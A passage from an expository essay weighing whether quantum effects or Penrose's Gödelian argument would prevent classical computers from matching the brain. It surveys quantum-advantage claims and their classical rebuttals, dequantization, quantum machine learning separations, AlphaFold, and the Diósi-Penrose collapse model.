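With the two shorter times, the dimers would behave like ordinary switches with some random flips, and the computation needed to simulate them would grow only in proportion to their number. If the dimers switched a hundred times faster, this would still be true for Tegmark's figure, and a nanosecond would be long enough for only about one step.

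A coherence time of 10⁻⁴ seconds would make direct simulation much harder. It means an error rate of about 0.1% per step, similar to the 0.15% that Kshetrimayum and colleagues give for two-qubit operations on Google's Willow chip, which runs close to absolute zero. Error correction can also work at this rate, if some mechanism carries it out.

Without error correction, larger quantum systems accumulate more errors. If a billion dimers each had a 0.1% chance of an error per step, about a million errors would occur each step. Schuster and colleagues proved that a computation on *n* qubits that is exponentially hard to simulate for most starting states must fail unless the noise rate is below roughly log²(*n*)/*n*. For a billion qubits, this threshold is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ if we ignore constant factors. An error rate of 0.1% is more than 2,000 times the threshold, and even the actin gel's rate of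 one in a million is slightly above it.

The threshold from Nelson and colleagues is around 7,000 steps at an error rate of 0.1%, again ignoring constant factors. In Orch OR, a superposition of a billion tubulins collapses after half a second, or 5 million steps. That is well past the threshold, so a classical computer would be able to sample the process in polynomial time. With the actin gel, the threshold rises to about 14 million steps and the theorem no longer covers the process. Whether direct simulation is feasible could therefore depend on how well the gel keeps ions away from microtubules.

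### Claims of quantum advantage and the classical replies

Since 2019, several companies have claimed that their quantum computers did something no classical computer could do in a reasonable time. These claims are the best available test of how reliably people can estimate the computing resources a simulation needs. Kshetrimayum and colleagues reviewed the claims up to 2025. They work for Multiverse Computing, a tensor-network company, so they have an interest in classical methods succeeding.

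| Claim | Quantum hardware | Classical cost claimed | Best classical reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 53 qubits, 200 seconds | 10,000 years | 86 seconds on 1,432 graphics processors |
| IBM, 2023 | 127 qubits | Beyond leading methods | Seconds per result for the shorter circuits |
| D-Wave, 2025 | Annealers with more than 1,000 qubits | Millions of years | Equal or better accuracy on some lattices |
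| Google, 2025 | 65 qubits, 2.1 hours | 3.2 years | None for the full experiment |
| IBM and partners, 2026 | Heron processor, in one of three experiments | No reliable method for the full problem | None that IBM accepts |

In Google's 2019 random circuit sampling experiment, a quantum chip ran a long sequence of random operations and produced strings of bits, some of which should appear more often than others. Noise reduced the fidelity to about 0.2%, so the output roughly resembled a mixture of 0.2% correct samples and 99.8% random strings.

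A classical simulation could therefore be almost as inaccurate. One team cut links in the tensor network, which greatly reduced the computation needed. Each cut halved the fidelity, so eight cuts left about 0.4%. This method took 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. In 2024, another team produced three million samples in 86 seconds, while Google's chip had taken 200 seconds to produce one million. A simulation of a noisy brain would have the same advantage, because it would have to be only as accurate as the brain.

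In 2023, IBM used a quantum computer to simulate a grid of interacting magnets. Its researchers compared the results with those from matrix product states and another kind of tensor network, both of which became less accurate as entanglement grew. Other researchers then built tensor networks with the same layout as IBM's chip. That layout has few short loops, so belief propagation worked extremely well. For circuits of five steps, one group needed less than ten seconds on a laptop and another needed about two seconds per data point. Both groups' results were more accurate than the quantum computer's.

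One setting of the experiment used only Clifford gates. Matrix product states, which represent the whole quantum state, were inaccurate near that setting, but a network that tracked the measured quantity backwards through the circuit gave the exact answer with a bond dimension of 1. The results for the 20-step circuits are less settled, because different classical methods give different answers over part of the range and nobody has an exact answer to compare them with.

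D-Wave's machines are annealers, which slowly change the forces on their qubits instead of running a sequence of separate operations. The company used them to simulate disordered magnets. It estimated that matching its largest results with matrix product states would take the Frontier supercomputer millions of years and about as much electricity as the world uses in a year. A group using belief propagation later achieved better accuracy than the annealer on square and diamond lattices and similar accuracy on cubic ones. The computation required grew only in proportion to the number of qubits. In one case, belief propagation took about an hour, while matrix product states had taken several days on the same type of processor.

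That reply is incomplete because the group did not attempt the most highly connected lattices, the largest three-dimensional systems or the longest annealing times. Hernández (2026), in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks*, likewise reported that classical calculation was more accurate for only some of these magnets.

### The claims that still stand

Google's Quantum Echoes experiment of October 2025 has held up better. The Willow chip ran a random circuit forwards, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards and measured another qubit. Without the disturbance, the backward run would return every qubit to its starting state, so the final measurement shows how far the disturbance has spread. In the hardest version, the chip ran the whole sequence twice, so the result depended on interference among a great many paths. Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer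 would need 3.2 years to simulate each 65-qubit circuit, about 13,000 times as long as Willow took.

The strongest challenge seemed likely to be belief propagation, which researchers had used to refute IBM's and D-Wave's claims but Google had not tested. Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026) found in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* that the method failed even on two circuits of 23 qubits. When they replaced the gates with weakly entangling ones, it gave accurate results with little computation, which suggests that entanglement was the obstacle. The researchers work for Google, so an independent attempt would be more convincing, but their explanation fits what is known about the method.

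Classical computers can simulate simpler versions of the experiment. One classical method has reproduced the single-pass version for up to 40 qubits, and Google expects it to work for 95 with a realistic amount of computing power. *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026) covers single-pass circuits whose qubits form a line. Google's hardest circuits used two passes on a two-dimensional grid of qubits.

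In July 2026, IBM made new claims based on three experiments, which its scientists challenged others to refute (Greene, 2026, *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*). In one, IBM and the company Algorithmiq simulated an irregular material. Leading classical methods gave conflicting answers, so the researchers could not use them to check the result. Instead, they deliberately changed the noise and repeated the calculation on several processors to see whether the answers stayed the same. IBM (2026) says that eight months after the problem's release, no classical method had reliably covered all of it. Stable answers are reassuring, but an error common to all the processors could also produce them.

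The output of random circuit sampling becomes impossible to check once the circuit is hard enough to be interesting. *Quantum computer completes verified task beyond practical reach of classical simulations* (2026) describes another of the experiments, in which IBM and the University of Chicago addressed this problem by giving the circuits a structure that reveals errors during the computation. The researchers say they proved that the structured circuits meet the same standards of hardness as random ones.

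Researchers have had little time to respond to the new claims, and IBM's 2023 claim did not last long. Google's 2019 estimate was too high by a factor of billions, although the later simulations also used different hardware. An early estimate that some quantum process in the brain would take too much computation to simulate would deserve similar caution, especially if no one had yet studied its structure.

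The classical simulations succeeded for specific reasons, however, such as low fidelity, a lattice with few loops, or correlations that stayed short. Bermejo and colleagues point out that many claims of quantum advantage remain unrefuted, though most concern contrived problems with no practical use. A brain that kept dozens of qubits as free of errors as Willow's, and entangled them as thoroughly, could be just as hard to simulate step by step.

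## Solving the same problem with a different classical algorithm

A classical program can match a quantum process without tracking its qubits if it uses a different method that gives equally good answers. The computation this takes depends on the problem, not on how the quantum process solves it. For example, simulating a device that multiplied seven by eight using a thousand entangled qubits might be infeasible, but anyone could get the same answer from a multiplication table.

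### Replacing superposition with sampling

Dequantization means finding a classical algorithm that removes most of the advantage claimed for a quantum one. The best-known case concerns recommendation systems, which suggest products to customers. *Quantum Recommendation Systems* (Kerenidis and Prakash, 2016) described a quantum algorithm for this task that was exponentially faster than any classical one then known.

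Kerenidis and Prakash represent people's preferences as a table with a row for each user and a column for each product. The system has only some of the entries. They assume that the full table is close to one of low rank, *k*, which roughly means that everyone's tastes are mixtures of *k* basic types. They mention systems with about 100 million users and a million products. Classical methods reconstructed an approximation of the whole table in advance, then took time proportional to *k* times the number of products to recommend products to each user.

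However, a good recommendation needs only one entry with a high value. The quantum algorithm puts a user's row into superposition, giving each product an amplitude proportional to its entry. It then keeps only the part of the row that fits the *k* main patterns in the table, which fills in the user's likely preferences. Measuring the state returns one product, with a probability proportional to the square of its new entry. The running time grows as a power of *k* and a power of the base-2 logarithm of the table's size, which is only about 47 for a table with 10¹⁴ entries.

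John Preskill's survey *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018) called the quantum algorithm for recommendation systems a significant speedup for a real-world application, but noted that nobody had a convincing argument that classical computers couldn't achieve a similar speedup. Ewin Tang tried to prove that they couldn't, but instead found a classical algorithm. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) showed that it was only polynomially slower than the quantum one.

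The key was how the data enters the quantum computer. Kerenidis and Prakash store each row as a tree. The bottom level holds the squares of the entries, and each point above it holds the sum of the two values directly below. For a row with the entries 3, 4, 0 and 0, the bottom level is 9, 16, 0 and 0, the next is 25 and 0, and the top is 25. A quantum computer can use these sums to prepare a superposition with amplitudes 3/5 and 4/5. A classical program can also use them, by starting at the top and choosing branches at random in proportion to the sums. It reaches the first product 36% of the time and the second 64% of the time, the same probabilities as measuring the superposition. With a million products, this takes about 20 steps.

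Tang's algorithm uses such samples in three stages.

1. It picks a small number of rows, favouring those with large entries, and estimates the table's main patterns from them. The number of rows depends on *k* and the permitted error, but not on the size of the table.
2. It estimates how closely the user's row matches each of these rows, again by sampling entries.
3. The matches describe the user's likely preferences as a weighted sum of the sampled rows. The algorithm proposes products from those rows and rejects some of them at random, so that the ones it keeps have the right probabilities.

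The program never reads or writes a complete row, so its running time barely depends on the number of products.

### The limits of dequantization

"Only polynomially slower" can still be very slow. Apart from a factor that depends on the user, Tang's proved running time is proportional to

*k*¹² log(*mn*) / (*ε*¹²*η*⁶),

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of users and products, and *ε* and *η* control two kinds of error. If *k* is 10 and both errors are 0.1, this is more than 10³⁰ steps. Reading all 10¹⁴ entries of the table would be far quicker.

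Tang suspected that the true exponents were much smaller. *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on problems such as film recommendations and found that it did better than the proved bounds suggest. But it did well only on very large tables with a low rank and a low condition number (the strongest pattern was not vastly stronger than the weakest). The paper points out that practical datasets are often sparse (mostly zeros) and high in rank, and that quantum algorithms can handle such data.

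Both recommendation algorithms also assume that the system already knows a constant fraction of everyone's preferences, which Tang calls impractical. Tang's result therefore matters more for judging quantum speedups than for making recommendations. *Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithms for Singular Value Transformation* (2019) describes how Tang soon matched a quantum algorithm for principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data varies. Tang suggested that, as a general rule, when a quantum learning algorithm assumes that data can be loaded quickly into a superposition, researchers should compare it with a classical algorithm that can sample the same data.

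Other quantum algorithms don't get their speed from the way data is stored. Shor's algorithm starts from a single number, so a classical algorithm would have no stored data to sample. An algorithm by Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd solves certain large, sparse systems of linear equations, which can encode any quantum computation. A fast classical method for all of these systems would therefore make BPP equal to BQP.

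Dequantization could work if the brain loaded stored memories into superposition and looked for a few broad patterns in them. A classical computer could store the same memories in a tree data structure and sample from it. If the brain's quantum algorithm relied on sparse, high-rank data or on a hidden period, like the one in factoring, dequantization would probably fail.

### Learning a quantum function from examples

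Tang had to understand the quantum algorithm before replacing it with a classical one, but nobody knows what algorithm the brain uses. Machine learning can start from examples of inputs and outputs instead.

Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, showed that examples can make a hard function easy. They considered a quantum circuit that takes *p* numbers as amplitudes, applies any sequence of operations and returns the average result of a measurement. If a classical computer could efficiently calculate this result for every circuit without examples, BPP would equal BQP. But the result always has a simple form, however long the circuit is. With two real inputs, *x* and *y*, it is

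*ax*² + *bxy* + *cy*²,

where *a*, *b* and *c* depend only on the circuit. Three suitable examples are enough to work out these numbers and predict every other result, without knowing what the circuit does.

With *p* inputs there are about *p*² such numbers, and the number of examples needed grows as *p*²/*ε*², where *ε* is the average error. A thousand inputs and an error of 0.1 would require about 100 million examples, ignoring constant factors, which is a lot but feasible. If the inputs were the 2⁵⁰ amplitudes of fifty qubits, all varying independently, more than 10³⁰ examples would be needed. This shortcut helps when the inputs vary in a modest number of ways, even if the process between input and output is extremely complicated.

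Huang and colleagues also devised a test for whether a quantum learner could outperform a classical one on a given set of inputs. Many learning methods predict the answer for a new example from its similarity to old ones. The test compares how a classical and a quantum method of this kind measure similarity, and gives a number, *g*. According to their error bounds, the classical method needs at most about *g*² times as many examples for the same accuracy. A small *g* therefore rules out a large quantum advantage, whatever the correct answers are. If *g* is large, some set of answers favours the quantum method, and the researchers showed how to construct one.

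They then tried classical and quantum methods on pictures of clothing, simulating up to 30 qubits. Classical methods were best at telling shirts from dresses. They were also competitive when the researchers replaced the real labels with the outputs of a quantum circuit. Quantum methods led by more than 20 percentage points only when the labels were designed to favour them, and the researchers say that more training data gradually reduces this lead. The researchers worked at Google, which builds quantum computers, so they had no obvious reason to favour classical methods.

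There are similar results for physical systems. In *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems*, Huang, Kueng and colleagues (2021) studied how to predict the ground state, or state of lowest energy, of a material whose properties depend on *m* adjustable settings, such as the strengths of the forces between atoms. For each training example, someone measures every qubit in a direction chosen at random from three and records the results. The program predicts the ground state for new settings by averaging these records, giving more weight to those from similar settings.

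They proved that the data and time required grow only polynomially with *m*. A classical algorithm without training data could not offer the same guarantee unless NP-complete problems had fast solutions. The proof applies only to properties that involve a few qubits at a time, in materials where forces act over short distances and the ground state stays clearly separated in energy from the next state. The number of examples grows as *m* to a power proportional to 1/*ε*, so halving the permitted error *ε* can raise it from a thousand to a million. The researchers showed that no learning method can avoid this growth without stronger assumptions about the material.

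A classical program that learns from examples still needs a source of them. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) proposes that quantum computers could generate training data, which classical computers would then use to learn and make predictions. If the brain is a quantum device, human speech and writing are already a huge collection of its outputs. A program could learn from them how people respond to questions, even if no one had found the brain's qubits.

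The theorems don't guarantee that this would work. Nobody knows whether the brain's supposed quantum function is smooth, or simple enough to learn from a realistic number of examples. Written answers also leave out much of what influenced the writer. But a function that comes from a quantum process can still be easy for a classical computer to learn.

### AlphaFold and protein structure

Predicting protein shapes is a practical example of replacing a simulation with learning. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The forces that fold it come from the quantum behaviour of electrons. Even simulations that approximate these forces classically have to move every atom in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes about 10¹² steps.

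Since 1994, researchers have tested methods for predicting protein structures in a contest called CASP, which *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes. Teams predict each structure from the protein's amino acid sequence while other groups determine it by experiment. Some teams started from physics and chemistry, and others from known structures of related proteins. Progress was slow until 2016, and teams still could not predict the structures of difficult proteins.

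DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) presented in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, won the 2020 contest with a total score of 244.0, against 92.1 for the second team, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Its median error in predicting protein backbones was about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, less than the width of a carbon atom.

AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species instead of simulating the electrons or the folding. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together over evolution, because a change in one can require a matching change in the other. A neural network uses these clues to predict where each part of the chain will be. The network learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 structures at the time. Rothman (2023) stresses in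 *Starting at Go* that determining such structures took decades of experiments.

The training data covered a small part of what AlphaFold now predicts. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. At the time, experiments had determined the positions of only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold's public database now has more than 214 million predicted structures, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*.

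Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced the next version, AlphaFold 3, in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. It also predicts how proteins combine with other molecules, including DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules (*The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review). *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction* reports that AlphaFold 3 is significantly more accurate than traditional docking programs, which calculate how a small molecule such as a drug fits into a protein.

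AlphaFold is strong evidence that learning can replace a detailed simulation of chemistry. It is weaker evidence about quantum computation, because a folding protein isn't known to run a quantum algorithm. Of the three claims about the brain, it mainly addresses the chemical one. AlphaFold also predicts a protein's finished shape, not the movements that lead to it. A substitute for a process in the brain might have to give the right output from moment to moment, which would probably take much more data.

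### Good answers to ordinary cases

AlphaFold can succeed even though protein folding is NP-hard in general, because it only has to handle proteins like those found in nature. Many other hard problems become manageable if a program can ignore the worst cases or accept a slightly imperfect answer.

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits a set of cities and returns to the start. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and every known method guaranteed to find the shortest one takes exponential time in the worst case. A much simpler method starts with any route and keeps replacing two of its links with two others whenever that shortens the route. On randomly placed cities, the result is usually about 5% longer than the best route.

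People seem to solve such problems approximately too. When psychologists asked volunteers to draw routes on maps with a few dozen cities or fewer, the routes were usually within several per cent of the shortest. The economist Herbert Simon used the term "satisficing" for the more general habit of searching until an option is good enough. To match people at such tasks, an AI only needs answers about as good as theirs, so a quantum speedup for finding the perfect answer may be irrelevant. Kerenidis and Prakash made a similar concession when they looked for one good product instead of reconstructing the whole table.

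Even approximate solutions can be hard to guarantee. Suppose a puzzle has many conditions, each requiring at least one of three different statements to have a given truth value. Choosing each statement's truth value by coin toss satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average, because a condition fails only if all three tosses go the wrong way. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even when it is possible to satisfy every condition. Quantum computers probably can't do this efficiently either. Yet classical programs routinely satisfy every condition in large puzzles of this kind from industry, because those puzzles are far from the worst case.

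For some problems, an approximate answer is useless. For example, 4 is close to a factor of 15, but knowing that doesn't help to factor 15. If thought depended on solving problems like this, a classical algorithm that only approximates the answer could not replace the quantum algorithm.

### A learning task without a classical shortcut

No theorem guarantees an efficient classical algorithm for every function that a quantum computer can compute efficiently. If BQP is larger than BPP, some of these functions have no such algorithm. Classical algorithms can still learn some of them from training data, as in the examples from Huang and colleagues. *A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning* (Liu, Arunachalam and Temme, 2020) describes a task where training data probably doesn't help.

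The task uses discrete logarithms. Dividing each of the first ten powers of 2, from 2¹ to 2¹⁰, by 11 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, so every number from 1 to 10 appears once. The discrete logarithm of a number is its position in this list. For 5 it is 4, because 2⁴ = 16 leaves a remainder of 5. Finding the position is easy here, but nobody knows a fast classical method when the prime in place of 11 has hundreds of digits. Shor's quantum algorithm can find it in polynomial time.

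We can turn the list into a learning problem by treating it as a circle, labeling half of it "yes" and the other half "no", and asking a learner to discover the rule from examples. If the first five numbers in the list are "yes", the numbers from 1 to 10 in their usual order have the labels no, yes, no, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, yes. These labels look random, but someone who knew the discrete logarithms would see two solid blocks and could easily label new numbers.

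Liu and colleagues proved that if discrete logarithms are as hard as researchers believe, no efficient classical learner can do noticeably better than guessing, which is 50% accurate. Their quantum learner reaches at least 99% accuracy in polynomial time, with a probability of at least two thirds. It turns each number into a superposition of that number and a long run of the numbers that follow it in the list. Numbers close together in the list have overlapping superpositions, so the learner can use the overlap to tell which examples belong together. A standard classical learning method then finds the boundary between the blocks. All the examples are classical, so this advantage doesn't depend on special access to the data.

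More examples don't help a classical learner, because a classical computer could have produced them itself. It can pick a position in the list, calculate the number there and attach the right label without solving a discrete logarithm. Molteni, Marshall and Dunjko (2025) explain in *Quantum machine learning advantages beyond hardness of evaluation* that data can't make a hard problem easy if a classical computer could generate that data.

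Many proven separations between quantum and classical learners are based on codebreaking problems. *Classical Hardness of Learning Functions of Hamiltonians* (2026) traces this approach back to Kearns and Valiant, who used such problems to construct functions that are hard to learn. *Relation between quantum advantage in supervised learning and quantum computational advantage* (2023) gives examples based on factoring. *Machine learning with minimal use of quantum computers* (2026) discusses a task based on cube roots in modular arithmetic, and notes that one version gives no advantage over a classical learner that is given the factors of a certain number in advance. A quantum advantage that seems unbeatable can therefore depend on a short piece of information that a classical machine needs to be given only once.

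Molteni and colleagues studied functions that a quantum computer can calculate efficiently and a classical one cannot. In their task, the learner only has to identify which function from a known family produced the data, not calculate it for new inputs. The paper proves that even this is exponentially harder for classical learners in a broad class of cases, unless BQP is much less powerful than researchers believe. Its examples come from physics rather than codebreaking.

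A second result in *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime*, which concerns learning from quantum examples, needs only a general cryptographic assumption, so it also doesn't rely on the difficulty of number theory problems such as factoring or discrete logarithms. The following table compares it with the other results.

| Result | Task | Examples | Quantum advantage | Unproved assumption |
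|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Label numbers by their discrete logarithms | Classical | 99% accuracy against about 50% | Discrete logarithms are hard |
| Molteni and colleagues | Identify the quantum function behind the data | Classical | Exponentially less time | BQP is not in certain classes close to NP |
| *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* | Do slightly better than guessing | Quantum | Polynomial time, which no classical learner can match | General cryptography |
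| *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* | Classify items or simplify data | Classical, one at a time | Exponentially less memory | None |

### Whether any human ability has this structure

The last result in the table is the closest to an everyday mental task. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* includes a test in which the program classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each review slightly rotates the quantum state. The researchers calculated that fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits could match classical methods that use up to a million times as much memory.

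However, a million times 60 is only 60 million stored numbers, about half a gigabyte, which fits in a phone. The researchers also say a classical computer with enough memory takes comparable time and may be faster in practice. They compared their method with general-purpose classical algorithms and left programs designed for a particular dataset to future work. Their proof that classical machines need so much memory uses specially constructed hard cases, so it doesn't show that they need that much for film reviews.

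The method is also difficult to carry out. In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) compared DNA sequences using a version that prepares the operations in advance. The circuits were too long for current quantum computers, and preparing the operations in advance gives up the guaranteed memory saving.

Liu's task suggests a way to recognise problems that are hard for classical programs to learn. If a human ability had the same structure, efficient classical programs would do no better than guessing, however many examples they received. Classical programs have long done better than guessing at recognising objects, translating sentences and choosing chess moves, so none of these abilities as a whole is like Liu's task. One of them could still contain a hard part that matters only in some cases, and a program would then improve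 with more data but stop short of human performance. To show this, someone would have to find cases where people succeed and classical programs do no better than chance, and then rule out ordinary causes such as missing information.

The tasks from physics are a more plausible exception, since scientists do try to identify the laws behind measurements of quantum systems. But this gives no reason to think their brains perform quantum computations. Physicists find such systems hard to analyse too, and rely on experiments, approximations and computers. A classical AI could use the same tools, including a quantum computer if one were available.

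## The claim that no algorithm could do what the brain does

Penrose argues that mathematicians can see truths that no algorithm could establish. Since the brain is a physical object, he infers that some law of physics must be noncomputable, and he thinks this law acts when gravity collapses a quantum superposition.

### Gödel's theorem and programs that never stop

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a computer to check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and sound if it proves only truths. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved.

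Penrose applies the theorem to statements that a particular computation never stops, which he calls P-sentences. Many mathematical problems have this form. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so it is true only if the search never stops.

Suppose that mathematicians use an algorithm, A, to identify computations that never stop. Given two numbers, *q* and *n*, A stops only if it has established that program number *q* runs forever on input *n*. Suppose also that A is sound.

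1. Give A the same number twice, so that it examines program *n* running on input *n*. A now needs only one number, so it is itself one of the numbered programs. Call it program *k*.
2. Run program *k* on the input *k*. It is now examining its own computation.
3. If it stopped, it would have established that it never stops. A sound algorithm can't do that, so it runs forever.
4. Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps and conclude that the computation runs forever. A cannot reach this conclusion, because it would have to stop to do so.

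Mathematicians who know that A is sound therefore know something that A can't establish, so A doesn't include all their methods. Adding that truth to A produces a new algorithm, but there is another truth that the new algorithm can't establish. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use any algorithm that they could know to be sound.

Penrose (1996) pointed out that none of the nine critics he was answering had disputed this conclusion. But the conclusion is weaker than the claim that no algorithm could do what mathematicians do. Penrose listed three ways the stronger claim could be false: human mathematical reasoning might be unsound, the algorithm might be unknowable, or people might know the algorithm without knowing that they use it. He considered all three logically possible but implausible.

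### Mathematicians make mistakes

Alan Turing responded to the Gödel argument in his paper on the Turing test. According to Aaronson's *Can computers become conscious?*, Turing saw no reason to require a machine to be infallible when people aren't. Aaronson adds that he can't just see which formal systems are consistent. He is very confident about the standard axioms of arithmetic, thinks the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent, and has no idea about some stronger systems. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a program from making such guesses by the same fallible process.

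Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that his argument concerns what they could perceive in principle. He asks how people could recognise and strive for a noncomputable ideal if they were only computers. He also warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse too.

However, people can correct errors without having an infallible method. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms for set theory until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them, and mathematicians then looked for better ones. A program could also drop axioms that lead to contradictions. Science would still work if human reasoning were reliable on the problems people normally face but unreliable on extremely complicated ones. To match human performance, an AI needs to match real mathematicians, who fall short of Penrose's ideal.

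### Algorithms too complicated to check

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, grants that human reasoning might be sound in principle but still sees no problem for AI. If a sound formal system F captured human reasoning, F could not prove its own consistency, so people could not establish that F is consistent either. This would not be surprising if F were as complicated as a brain.

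Penrose argues that mathematicians could check the formal system F by looking at its axioms and rules one at a time, since they would not rely on a rule they found dubious. Chalmers answers that a simulated brain or a neural network doesn't consist of recognisable axioms and rules. Logicians can translate any such program into a formal system, but the resulting rules may be as complicated as the program.

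Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, describes a program that simulates every particle in Penrose's brain and prints "does not halt" whenever the simulated Penrose says he is convinced that some computation never stops. This is an algorithm for judging P-sentences, but the real Penrose could not read all of it in his lifetime. He might trust it because he trusts himself and believes it is an accurate copy. His evidence would then be empirical, though, and Gödel's theorem only limits what a system can prove by its own methods.

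Penrose replies that AI researchers would know the procedures they had used to train or evolve a mathematical robot, even if the resulting program was too complicated to understand. He argues that the robot could use this knowledge to construct the formal system behind its own beliefs, and that Gödel's argument would then apply.

This describes modern neural networks well, since their developers know the training procedure but can't use the trained weights to prove that the networks are reliable. But knowing how a system was made doesn't establish that all its conclusions are true. A simple training procedure can produce a system that is sometimes wrong, or one that is always right without anyone being able to prove it.

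Gödel could not rule out a sound theorem-proving machine that matched human mathematical insight but whose soundness people could never perceive. According to Penrose, *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) mentioned a related possibility, that if the mind is an algorithm, there may be problems about whole-number equations that no human could ever solve. Penrose conceded that, put this way, such an algorithm did not seem out of the question. He also accepted Feferman's corrections to some of his logic, but said they did not affect his main argument.

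Penrose's remaining objection is that such an algorithm could hardly have evolved, because it would have to handle mathematics far beyond anything that helped our ancestors survive. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which people later applied to mathematics. At a 2016 symposium, Aaronson heard him suggest relying on this argument instead of Gödel's theorem. Aaronson replied that claims that something could not have evolved have a poor record in biology.

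The evolutionary argument also needs a reason to think that general understanding is not an algorithm, because evolution could have favoured a general learning algorithm for the same reasons that Penrose gives for understanding. The Gödel argument was supposed to provide that reason, so the evolutionary argument can't replace the Gödel argument.

### The argument from "I am F"

Penrose has another version of the argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect F and check that it is sound. Chalmers thought most critics had overlooked it and found it much more challenging. In simplified form, a mathematician reasons as follows:

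1. Suppose that F captures every method of proof available to me. Call this assumption "I am F".
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. If I add the statement "I am F" to F, the larger system F′ is sound too.
3. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove that sentence.
5. But I reached it using only my own methods and the assumption "I am F", which are exactly what F′ contains. F′ should therefore be able to prove it, which is a contradiction.

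Penrose attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a formal system could capture human reasoning, while Chalmers attributes it to the claim in step 2 that people know their own methods are sound.

To show this, he constructs a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". Someone who believed it would believe something false. A reasoner certain of its own soundness would conclude that it doesn't believe the sentence, and therefore that the sentence is true. But then it would believe the sentence, which makes the sentence false. The contradiction arises for any such reasoner that can do basic logic and arithmetic and keep track of its own beliefs, whether or not it is a computer. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound but can't know it with complete certainty.

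Penrose answers that the contradiction disappears if a reasoner makes claims only about P-sentences. He imagines a noncomputable being that judges every P-sentence correctly. The being can consistently trust its own judgments, because a statement about its beliefs is not about an ordinary computation and so is not a P-sentence.

This answer works for the being he describes, but an algorithm can't use it, because "this algorithm never outputs that sentence" is a P-sentence. If people knew with certainty that they were sound about P-sentences, Penrose would have a strong case that they were not algorithms. But his example shows only that such knowledge is possible for a noncomputable being, not that people have it. A mathematician's confidence in accepted methods of proof can be well founded without being certain knowledge.

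### From mathematics to gravity

In *Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) argue that if the Gödel argument succeeds, the noncomputable ingredient must lie where current physics is incomplete. They see quantum measurement as the only serious candidate. Quantum theory has one rule for how a state changes when nobody measures it and another for measurements. The first is continuous and deterministic, while the second makes the state jump at random to one of the possible outcomes. But a measuring device is made of atoms, which should obey the first rule, and the theory doesn't explain when the second takes over.

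Penrose's answer is objective reduction, the gravitational collapse on which Orch OR relies. The expected lifetime of a superposition is

τ ≈ ħ/*E*_G,

where *E*_G measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements of mass. The physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed a similar formula earlier. In the form given by Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, the energy is

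*E*_G = (*G*/2) ∬ δρ(**r**) δρ(**r**′) / |**r** − **r**′| d³**r** d³**r**′.

Here *G* is the gravitational constant and δρ is the density of matter in one arrangement minus its density in the other. The integral adds up the contributions from every pair of points where the arrangements differ, and points that are closer together contribute more. For a uniform ball of mass *m* and radius *R* in two well-separated places, it comes to about 1.2*Gm*²/*R*.

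A water droplet with a radius of one micrometre would therefore stay in superposition for about 0.08 seconds. For balls of the same density, the energy grows as the fifth power of the radius, so a droplet a tenth as wide would stay in superposition for about two hours, and one ten times as wide for less than a microsecond.

The formula gives a lifetime but doesn't specify which outcome occurs. In Orch OR, noncomputability could enter at this point. When many tubulins are in superposition, Penrose wrote in 1996, "Nature must make a choice" between their possible states, and the choice could change the strength of connections between neurons. He suggested that this choice follows a noncomputable law. But he admitted that his reasons for expecting such a law were far from conclusive, and the theory that would contain it doesn't yet exist.

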